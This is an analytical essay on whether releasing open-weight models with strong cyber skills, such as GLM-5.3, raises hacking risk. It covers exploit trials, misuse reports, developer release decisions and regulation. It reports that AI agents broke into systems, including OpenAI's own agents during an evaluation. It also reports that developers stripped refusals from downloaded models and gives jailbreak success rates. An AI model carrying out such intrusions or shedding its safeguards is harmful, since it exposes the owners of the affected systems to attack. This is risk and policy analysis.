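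Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. Its researchers told the model which version of a browser to attack and gave it access to the public code changes made since that version came out. The model had to pick out the security fixes, choose useful flaws and build an exploit that could read a file when somebody opened a web page. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000.

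Even the slowest of these would leave an attacker about 17 days of a 19-day gap. Skilled people could already work this quickly on easier targets. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst with more than ten years' experience, used a language model to build an exploit in half an hour from published fixes to React, a widely used tool for making websites. Epoch's result is more worrying in one respect, because GLM-5.3 worked autonomously against a browser with several layers of protection.

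GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases, but each time it escaped the sandbox by rediscovering and using the same previously unpublished flaw. If Mozilla had fixed that flaw in early September, the model might have found another, or it might have failed on all six releases. The trial shows that GLM-5.3 could reliably break Firefox as it stood that autumn. It is much weaker evidence about other browsers, or about Firefox since Mozilla fixed the flaw in version 159.0 on 27 October.

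Mozilla published a plan to reduce the problem two days later. Thomas writes in *Firefox* that Mozilla wants to schedule some fixes by layer of defence, so that fixes for two flaws an attacker could combine are less often visible at the same time. It already keeps some tests private until users have the update, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. These measures would give an attacker fewer hints for finding the second flaw. They probably would not have stopped GLM-5.3 in Epoch's trial, because the model found its sandbox flaw without the help of a published fix.

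The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch had spent about $100,000. How reassuring this is depends on how Epoch divided the money. If it paid for 100 independent attempts at $1,000 each, the success rate could still be almost 3% per attempt. At that rate, an exploit would cost about $34,000 on average, which an organised criminal group could easily afford. If it paid for a few very long attempts, we would learn less about what many short ones could achieve. Either way, Chrome was much harder than Firefox for this model, and a better model might succeed.

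### What defenders have done with the same skill

Z.ai launched a public ledger of security flaws alongside GLM-5.3. The ledger documented 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai added training that rewarded the model for finding flaws.

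The ledger averages nine flaws per project, but it does not separate those that maintainers have confirmed or fixed from the rest. The two counts can differ greatly. In an open-ended search described in the CyberGym paper, models produced 759 crashes across 60 projects. Noze notes in its commentary, *GLM-5.3*, that only 35 still affected the latest version, and that these came from nine distinct unknown flaws. Those were raw crashes found by older models, so Z.ai's ledger should contain far fewer duplicates and false leads. But without figures for confirmed and fixed flaws, nobody can tell how much safer the 269 projects have become.

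Somebody also has to check the reports, and many of the people who do this are volunteers. If each report took four hours (an invented figure), checking all 2,436 would take about 9,700 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, before anyone wrote a fix.

Mozilla's figures are more useful because they count fixes. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox team fixed 22 flaws it found with Claude Opus 4.6, then found 271 with the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The team argues that attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months of expert effort finding a single flaw, and that this advantage shrinks when defenders can also find flaws with little effort.

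GLM-5.3 nevertheless found a way out of the Firefox sandbox in releases from months after that clean-up. Either the earlier search missed the flaw or newer code introduced it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this means that even a well-funded team with early access to one of the best models had not yet reached the point where extra searching leaves attackers no flaws to find. Epoch's work did lead Mozilla to make one more fix, an example of outsiders using an open model to make software safer.

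Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 while investigating its July 2026 breach, after hosted models refused to help with parts of the work. Investigators have to examine an intruder's commands and code, and a filter can easily mistake that for an attack. The case is good evidence that open weights can help a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing a model with expert exploit skills, because GLM-5.2 was fairly poor at building exploits and Hugging Face mainly needed a capable model that would not refuse.

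### Evidence of use by attackers

Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release in June, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios. An analyst at another security firm, Halcyon, said that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen access to hosted models could now build their own tools from the free weights. Kumari reports that several developers published versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals within days of that model's launch.

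Forum posts and downloads show interest and access, but not that anyone broke into a system. In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, the GuidePoint consultant said he thought many of the AI-made exploits and malware that researchers had found in real use were not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use language models at scale.

There is better evidence that attackers have succeeded with AI of some kind. IT Brew's *What you need to know about Google’s AI exploit discovery* describes the first time Google's threat researchers identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit apparently developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, but the attacker also needed a valid password. Google believes it prevented a planned mass attack. It does not think the attacker used its Gemini model, but it did not identify which model was used.

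Two larger cases became public in October, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* summarises both. Reuters reported that a criminal's AI agents broke into more than 100 companies on their own, and Microsoft announced that an attacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. The summary does not name the model behind either campaign. Either could have used open weights, a hosted model whose safeguards had failed, or both.

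People sometimes fill this gap by showing that AI could have carried out an attack. After somebody attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October, many people speculated that AI was involved. Researchers at the security firm Claroty then used AI to build working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. This makes the theory plausible, but people broke into industrial equipment long before language models existed, and nobody has publicly confirmed how this attack was done.

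Some of the speed-up also came before either GLM release, so GLM-5.2, which came out in June, cannot explain it. In late April 2026, a security team published a serious Linux flaw that it had found with a one-hour AI scan, and Iranian attackers were exploiting it within days, according to The Decoder. The next week, another researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors to give them time to fix a related problem. The embargo lasted a few hours because other people had independently found and published the same kind of flaw, and attacks began within a day.

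### Black October

In the third week of October 2026, so many serious flaws and break-ins became public that security professionals started calling the month "Black October". The most alarming were two flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take control of a web server over the internet. PHP is the programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language researchers can identify.

The PHP maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of the fix so that website owners could prepare. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that somebody accidentally released a video demonstrating the attack, and that others worked out the details from it with the help of AI. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early, which gave attackers more clues. Several European governments took websites offline until they could install the update.

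Open-weight models do not seem to have found the flaws. In *Black October*, Sundararajan says two groups found them separately: the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's models, and Google's subsidiary Wiz, using in-house models. Both were working defensively and reported what they found. The table lists the month's main events and the model these accounts link to each.

| Event | Reported role of AI | Model named |
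|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP | Defenders used it to find them | OpenAI's models and Wiz's in-house models |
| Microsoft update covering more than 1,400 flaws | Apparently helped to find many of them | Anthropic's Claude |
| Very weak encryption keys issued by the Indian company eMudhra | "Possibly" used to find them, according to the company | None |
| Flaws in GitLab and Java | Probably used to find them | None |
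| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | A criminal used AI agents | None |
| ARTEX attacks on hundreds of organisations | An attacker automated the work | None |
| Exploits for six Firefox releases | Epoch's controlled trial | GLM-5.3 |

Only one event in the table is clearly linked to an open-weight model, and it is a laboratory trial. Black October is therefore connected to open release mostly by timing. Defenders using hosted models found the best-documented flaws, and would have found them even if Z.ai had published nothing.

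Open models could still have helped attackers once details of the PHP flaws were public. Attackers then needed only an exploit, and Epoch's trial shows that GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into exploits. The head of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, said that attempts to use the PHP flaws rose from thousands before the leak to millions. Nobody has published a breakdown of which tools the attackers used, and a widely shared demonstration was simple enough that many of them may not have needed a model.

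The number of attempts is also a poor measure of harm, since one person with a script can make a million of them. The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, a Reuters report from 23 October, quotes the research head of the security firm Hunt.io as saying that the criminals he tracked had apparently failed to produce a working tool by the previous afternoon. Cloudflare's chief executive had seen only anecdotal evidence of successful attacks. Both assessments were made only about a day after the fix came out. The first fix did not cover older versions of PHP, so some sites remained exposed for longer.

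The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of published flaws had doubled in a year, and Google's threat researchers reported a similar increase in the monthly rate. But a published flaw is one that somebody has reported, often so that others can fix it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic ones that attackers would struggle to use. A large rise in published flaws could therefore accompany more attacks, fewer attacks later, or both.

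### How much misuse would become visible

Published cases probably understate misuse of open models more than misuse of hosted ones. A host that catches an attacker may describe the case in a report. If the attacker instead runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines, neither Z.ai nor the victim can tell that the model was involved unless the attacker leaves traces. A list of known AI-assisted attacks will therefore overrepresent hosted models, even if attackers prefer open ones. This is a good reason not to treat the empty cells in the table as evidence that GLM-5.3 was harmless.

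Some intrusions also take months to discover. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* lists among the October incidents a compromise of the update servers of AOMEI, a backup software maker. The attackers had been sending out malicious files from April to July, so a count of intrusions made in May would have missed the compromise. Spies have more reason than ransomware gangs to stay hidden, because a gang has to announce itself to get paid.

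A moderate increase could be invisible even with good records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations suffer a break-in each month and a model release raises this to 1,050. If break-ins were independent events, the difference between two monthly counts would have a standard deviation of:

√(1,000 + 1,050) ≈ 45

The extra 50 break-ins would be hard to distinguish from chance. If only a fifth of break-ins became public within three months, the visible increase would be ten, with a standard deviation of about 20. A rise from 1,000 to 1,300 would be much easier to see because it would add 60 public cases, with a standard deviation of about 21. Real counts vary more than this because one flaw can lead to many break-ins at once. The public record for September and October can therefore rule out an enormous rise in openly visible attacks, but a rise of 5% or 10% could easily have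 gone unnoticed.

Even a clear increase would be hard to attribute to one model, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and defenders were publishing record numbers of flaws throughout. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Z.ai had kept its weights private and everything else had stayed the same.

A partial substitute would be to compare targets that the model can exploit with similar ones that it can't. If GLM-5.3 had made a difference, attacks on Firefox users should have risen after August by more than attacks on Chrome users:

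estimated effect = (change in attacks on Firefox) − (change in attacks on Chrome)

Anything that affected both browsers equally would cancel out. The estimate would still be rough, because known attacks on up-to-date browsers are rare and criminals may prefer Chrome for its much larger user base. Security firms that investigate break-ins could do more by recording any model files, prompts or agent logs they recover, so that at least some cases have a firm attribution.

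### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. The company warned that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread to people who would not use them safely. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos.

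Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued that spring that the reaction was exaggerated. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he nevertheless accepted that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than earlier worries about open models and biology. In the autumn he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that there would have been more incidents, but that existing trends would have accelerated without a sudden jump in risk.

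After Black October began, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He admitted that he should have defined "fine", and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. He now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He thinks "fine" is still a fair description for someone who already assumed that AI would bring serious difficulties, but that for anyone else it understates what is coming.

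He also used Epoch's Firefox trial to support his case, since an attacker with that exploit still has to set up a malicious page and get Firefox users to visit it. This is a fair point about a single exploit, but it is less reassuring about many exploits at $1,000 each, because criminals already know how to draw people to malicious pages and could reuse the same methods for each one.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic view the same model's release quite differently. They judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can benefit too. Their view is compatible with much of what Lambert says, because they are describing what attackers could do and he is describing what had visibly happened. They disagree mainly about how long it takes for new capabilities to lead to visible attacks. UNN's *Cybersecurity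 experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* reports that Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, predicted a "tsunami of vulnerabilities". Elsewhere he said that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. He was talking about AI in general, not open weights in particular, but if he is right about the timing, one or two months without visible attacks would prove very little about a release's risk.

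A bigger problem for Lambert's conclusion about April is that selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview for more than four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. By then they had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, and Mozilla had shipped its 271 fixes. The autumn of 2026 therefore shows what happened when an open model of roughly this strength appeared after defenders had a head start. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it while all those flaws were still there. Lambert could reply that small projects and poorly funded defenders would also have had it four months sooner. That might have made up for some of the harm, but the events after August don't show how much.

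A separate argument favours waiting to see what happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* contrasts criminal hacking with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond. Hacking already happens every day, and if open models made it much worse, people would notice the damage and could react. The argument holds reasonably well for ransomware, because victims know they have been attacked, but less well for espionage. It is also more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict future models than to a laboratory that cannot recall what it publishes.

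## How developers have decided, and what rules ask of them

OpenAI, Z.ai and the Swiss project Apertus considered offensive use before publishing the weights of general models, but they tested very different things. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the weights of their strongest models. They offer a general model widely and reserve a more permissive one for users they have vetted.

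| Case | Evidence before release | What the developer published | Outside checks | Conditions for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, weights, August 2025 | Worst-case training in biology and cybersecurity | Paper and model card, but not the biology threshold | Three reviewers of the method, one of which also ran tests | Permissive licence |
| GLM-5.3, weights, August 2026 | Benchmarks, then two weeks of evaluation with selected partners | Benchmark scores and methods | Unnamed partners before release; CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular afterwards | Security review for very large hosting companies |
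| Apertus 1.5, weights, 2026 | Benchmarks and manual tests, including versions without refusals | Scores and short summaries; full review on request | Three Swiss organisations before release | Download after accepting a use policy |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, hosted, 2026 | OpenAI's tests of skill and refusals | Scores for both models | AISI tested Sol on a simulated network | Identity checks, monitoring and approved uses for Cyber |
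| Claude Mythos Preview, hosted, April 2026 | Anthropic's tests of exploit skill | Announcement and counts of flaws found | CAISI ran it on several benchmarks | Selected defenders only |

### What Z.ai did with its two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen list three kinds of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

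Z.ai said in its announcement that partners would evaluate the model "in controlled settings" (quoted in Knight (2026), *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*). It did not say which attacks they would try, whether they would retrain the model, or what result would lead it to withhold the weights.

Z.ai does not appear to have published the results either. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the benchmarks in detail, including time limits, software versions and the websites the model could reach, but it gives no refusal rates, findings from the partners or scores for a fine-tuned version. The technical report it cites is about GLM-5, an earlier model. The main cyber scores were already public on 14 August, so they cannot show what Z.ai learned in the following two weeks.

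The extra safeguards also did little to protect the downloadable model, because screening and monitoring do not come with the weights. Irregular saw no refusals from the official release, according to Help Net Security. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on those results.

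The same problem affects Z.ai's promise to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Everyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's skills, so Z.ai can keep that promise only on its own service. According to Axios, the company acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

A larger gap in the delay was the smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released Flash's weights under the standard MIT licence, apparently while the full model was still on hold. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze's commentary, *GLM-5.3*. An Anthropic researcher later used Flash to build a working exploit from two known flaws. A developer that delays one model for safety should check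 whether a smaller one from the same family needs the same treatment.

Two weeks is also a very short head start for defenders. Using Commey's formula with the same illustrative rates that gave a one-year head start a 70% chance of success:

P(success) = 2.5 / 3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 14/365)) ≈ 9%

The delay could still have been worthwhile as a last check for serious problems, if Z.ai was willing to cancel the release over any it found. Z.ai had announced the timing in advance and broadly kept to it. Noze says the weights appeared on 25 August, while the German site KIberblick gives 28 August in its article *GLM-5.3*. Keeping to the schedule doesn't prove that the evaluation was a formality, but without a published threshold, nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether it was.

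### The licence clause for very large companies

Z.ai's licence for the full model follows the MIT text almost word for word and expressly permits fine-tuning, but it adds one unusual condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months.

The clause covers services that give customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, parameters or training data, which includes fine-tuning services. It does not cover finished products with the model built in, or companies that only pass requests to another host. Z.ai decides what the review examines and how.

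Few companies are big enough for the clause to apply, and those are probably already the hosts best able to filter requests and investigate customers. A small host with lax controls needs no review, nor does someone running the model privately on rented machines. The clause could make some large cloud services safer if Z.ai's review is strict, but Z.ai has not committed to any particular test. The clause also gives Z.ai some commercial leverage over its largest potential hosting competitors.

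### Why Apertus went ahead

Apertus is a project of the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. For version 1.5, it published models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with the training data, code and many intermediate versions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* how the project decided this was safe.

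The team ran ordinary safety benchmarks. Because anyone can remove an open model's refusals, it also made versions of each release candidate without refusals and tested them by hand. The project's safety lead then made a recommendation. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release.

Three outside organisations also received early access, including to the versions without refusals. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested for offensive hacking ability. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence department, assessed overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, a federal laboratory, tested for the ability to help with chemical, biological and similar weapons.

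Orange found that the models had limited use for attackers and performed well below other common open-weight models. It also found that they did not follow output formats reliably enough to automate attacks, which requires writing each command in exactly the right form. The Apertus team decided that the findings did not justify blocking the release.

However, unreliable formatting is one of the easier weaknesses to fix with training. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on a tool-calling test rose from 58.0 in version 1.0 to 70.1 in version 1.5. The improvement in Cisco's smallest Antares model probably came partly from the same kind of learning. Xu and colleagues describe testing the models with refusals removed, but they describe no attempt to train them for offensive work, so Orange's result is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could make of them.

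The decision is still easy to defend on marginal risk, because an attacker with the skill to retrain Apertus could retrain a much stronger open model instead. Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited capability. Its refusals are not strong. On one benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when the testers used human-written jailbreaks. This reasoning will fail if a later version catches up with the best open models, and the project would then need a worst-case test.

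Apertus published more about its decision process than Z.ai did, but it did not publish all of the evidence. The team withheld its manual test criteria because they could help attackers, and offers the full review on request. The public report summarises Orange's findings without scores, so readers will struggle to tell how much closer to usable the next version is.

Anyone downloading the final models has to accept a use policy, and the project can send updates to people who deploy them, which would help it warn cooperative users about a problem. But the Apache 2.0 licence lets users pass copies on, so other people can get the weights without going through the project.

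### Keeping the permissive model on the developer's machines

OpenAI was already preparing a trusted-access programme in December 2025, when it warned that coming models might reach the High level in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes the other safeguards it planned, including monitoring, training against harmful requests and tests by outside specialists.

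The programme, now part of Daybreak, effectively has three tiers. Most customers use the general model with all its safeguards. Approved defenders can use it without some of the filters. A smaller group gets the Cyber model, which OpenAI trained to help with work the general model refuses. OpenAI can adjust each tier as it learns more.

Anthropic first offered a single restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive use through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Chmura (2026), *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. It later offered two models, Claude Fable 5 for general customers and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. The two differ only in their cybersecurity safeguards, which would be of little use if Anthropic published the weights. Google also restricts its Flash Cyber model to vetted users.

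Hosting a model lets its developer withdraw it, but also lets a government force a withdrawal. In June 2026, the US government decided to block foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) says the suspension raised concerns about the reliability of US AI infrastructure. A hospital that had built its security checks around Fable 5 would have lost them through no fault of its own. No government could have cut off access to copies of GLM-5.2 already on people's machines.

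### Complaints about restricted access

Security researchers outside the vetted groups have found the strongest models expensive and hard to get. Even paying customers may not get help. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face respond to a break-in on its own systems. Vetting takes time, so a team that applies only after a break-in may get an answer too late.

Z.ai used these complaints to promote GLM-5.3, arguing that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools, and that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams needed them too. Guillermo Rauch, head of the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find flaws in websites and that its low cost would make it valuable to defenders.

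Defenders could get some of this benefit without open weights. At launch, Z.ai began Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to the model, and offered a code-scanning service called OpenVuln. Both can run on Z.ai's own machines, so neither required it to publish the weights. But neither can keep users' code private from Z.ai, which would matter a great deal to a company scanning secret code.

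Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. If so, restricting Mythos hinders well-equipped defenders less than the complaints suggest and well-equipped attackers less than Anthropic hopes.

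### How OpenAI and Anthropic reacted

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page and wrote that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He called the break-in at Hugging Face a watershed because it gave an early view of what typical attackers would soon be able to do. He advised organisations to scan their own systems with AI before attackers did.

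Knight pointed out that OpenAI would like them to use its AI for this. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the break-in during one of its evaluations. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can cause damage, but it involved a closed model under its developer's control, so it hardly shows that open weights are the main danger.

Anthropic tested the published model before commenting on it. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", and contrasted this with Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. Their criticism is more useful than Brockman's prediction because it rests on results that others could check. But it doesn't address whether stronger refusals would have helped much, given that Anthropic's researchers could weaken the ones GLM-5.3 had.

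Both companies sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and would gain customers if governments restricted open weights, so independent support for their claims is worth looking for. CAISI and Irregular provide some, as both also found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model they had tested for cyber work. Neither group measured how much the model's release had increased actual attacks.

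### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets the most specific legal duties for powerful general models. It excuses developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or public. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk, even one with open weights, must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

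The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate for pretraining is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at a plausible rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ per second per chip. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so its pretraining would cross the threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens. Its extra post-training also counts, but Z.ai has not said how much there was.

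All three published models could therefore fall below the automatic threshold, even though one of them can build browser exploits. The European Commission can still apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold by designating it on other grounds, including its capabilities. But designation takes time, and the developer may have published the weights by then.

The Act requires adversarial testing but does not say that the developer must fine-tune the model first. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories must assess risks including offensive cyber capability, and the code gives fine-tuning as an example of how evaluators can bring out a model's full ability. Under the code, evaluators' methods should match those of realistic attackers, and safeguards should withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer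 releases the model.

A developer that publishes weights would find it hard to follow the code without testing some fine-tuned versions. But the code does not specify how much training to do or how many methods to try, so a developer could say it had used fine-tuning after either an afternoon of removing refusals or months of reinforcement learning.

People who retrain somebody else's model seldom take on the full duties of a provider. The Commission's guidelines generally treat them as the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 7 × 10²⁴ operations, that threshold is about 2.3 × 10²⁴. A security variant made with low-rank adapters would use far less, so the original developer's test may be the only one the rules can require.

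### What American and Chinese rules require

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. That excludes gpt-oss, Apertus 1.5 and almost certainly GLM-5.3. Developers must publish a report when they release or substantially modify a covered model. Large developers must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and summarise the results of their assessments.

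SB 53 would apply to a developer's own substantially modified variant if the developer made it available. The law does not require the developer to build and test a worst-case variant before publishing the general model. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which also relies on developers' own safety plans.

The federal government has mostly acted through reviews and controls on access. Knight reported in August 2026 that the government was reviewing frontier models as part of their release and developing a framework for their cyber capabilities, but had not yet decided what to do about open models. Its block on foreign access to Fable 5 shows that it can act forcefully against a hosted American model, but it has much less power over weights published in Beijing.

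CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 only after Z.ai had published them, and did not retrain either for offensive work. Such assessments can help defenders see what to prepare for, but they come too late to affect the release.

China's main binding rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of some of these services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Official technical guidance includes a test of whether the model refuses questions it should refuse, with a minimum refusal rate of 95%. The guidance is mostly about prohibited content and doesn't call for tests of fine-tuned versions. A model could pass while being very good at exploits.

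These rules were not written to cover publishing weights for people abroad to download. Wagner's remark that Z.ai's delay was a first also suggests that Chinese law had not required laboratories to wait. The company seems to have delayed voluntarily, so a competitor could release without waiting.

### Releasing a model in stages

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* for degrees of openness that depend on the evidence of safety, rather than a single choice between open and closed. Z.ai's plan has a similar structure, with access for selected partners first and everyone else later. The main difference is that Z.ai's stages followed a schedule. In a stricter version, the developer would move to the next stage only after meeting a condition it had set beforehand.

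The table shows how the laboratory with a coding model and an expert security variant could do this, using elements of the cases above.

| Stage | Who gets what | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted hosting | Selected defenders use the general model and the variant | Maintainers have fixed most of the serious flaws that the defenders found |
| General hosting | Everyone can use the general model, with filters and monitoring | Worst-case training stays below the laboratory's limit, or equal models are already public |
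| Limited weights | Outside testers receive the general model's weights under contract | The testers fail to beat the limit with their own training methods |
| Public weights | Anyone can download the general model | None, because the laboratory can't go back |

The developer can reverse the two hosted stages completely. Sharing the weights with a limited group is riskier because any recipient could leak or lose them. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of a leak or loss (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With five organisations it would be about 5%. Letting testers retrain and study the model on the laboratory's own machines would reduce the risk further.

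During general hosting, the laboratory could also offer fine-tuning as a service to customers it has vetted. It would then see how much outsiders improve the model with their own data and ideas, which no internal team can fully predict. If a customer working on ordinary software repair also doubled the model's exploit score, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, the laboratory would learn this while it could still withhold the weights. Customers who intend harm would be less likely to use a service that can inspect their training data, so finding no rise in the score would be much weaker evidence than finding one.
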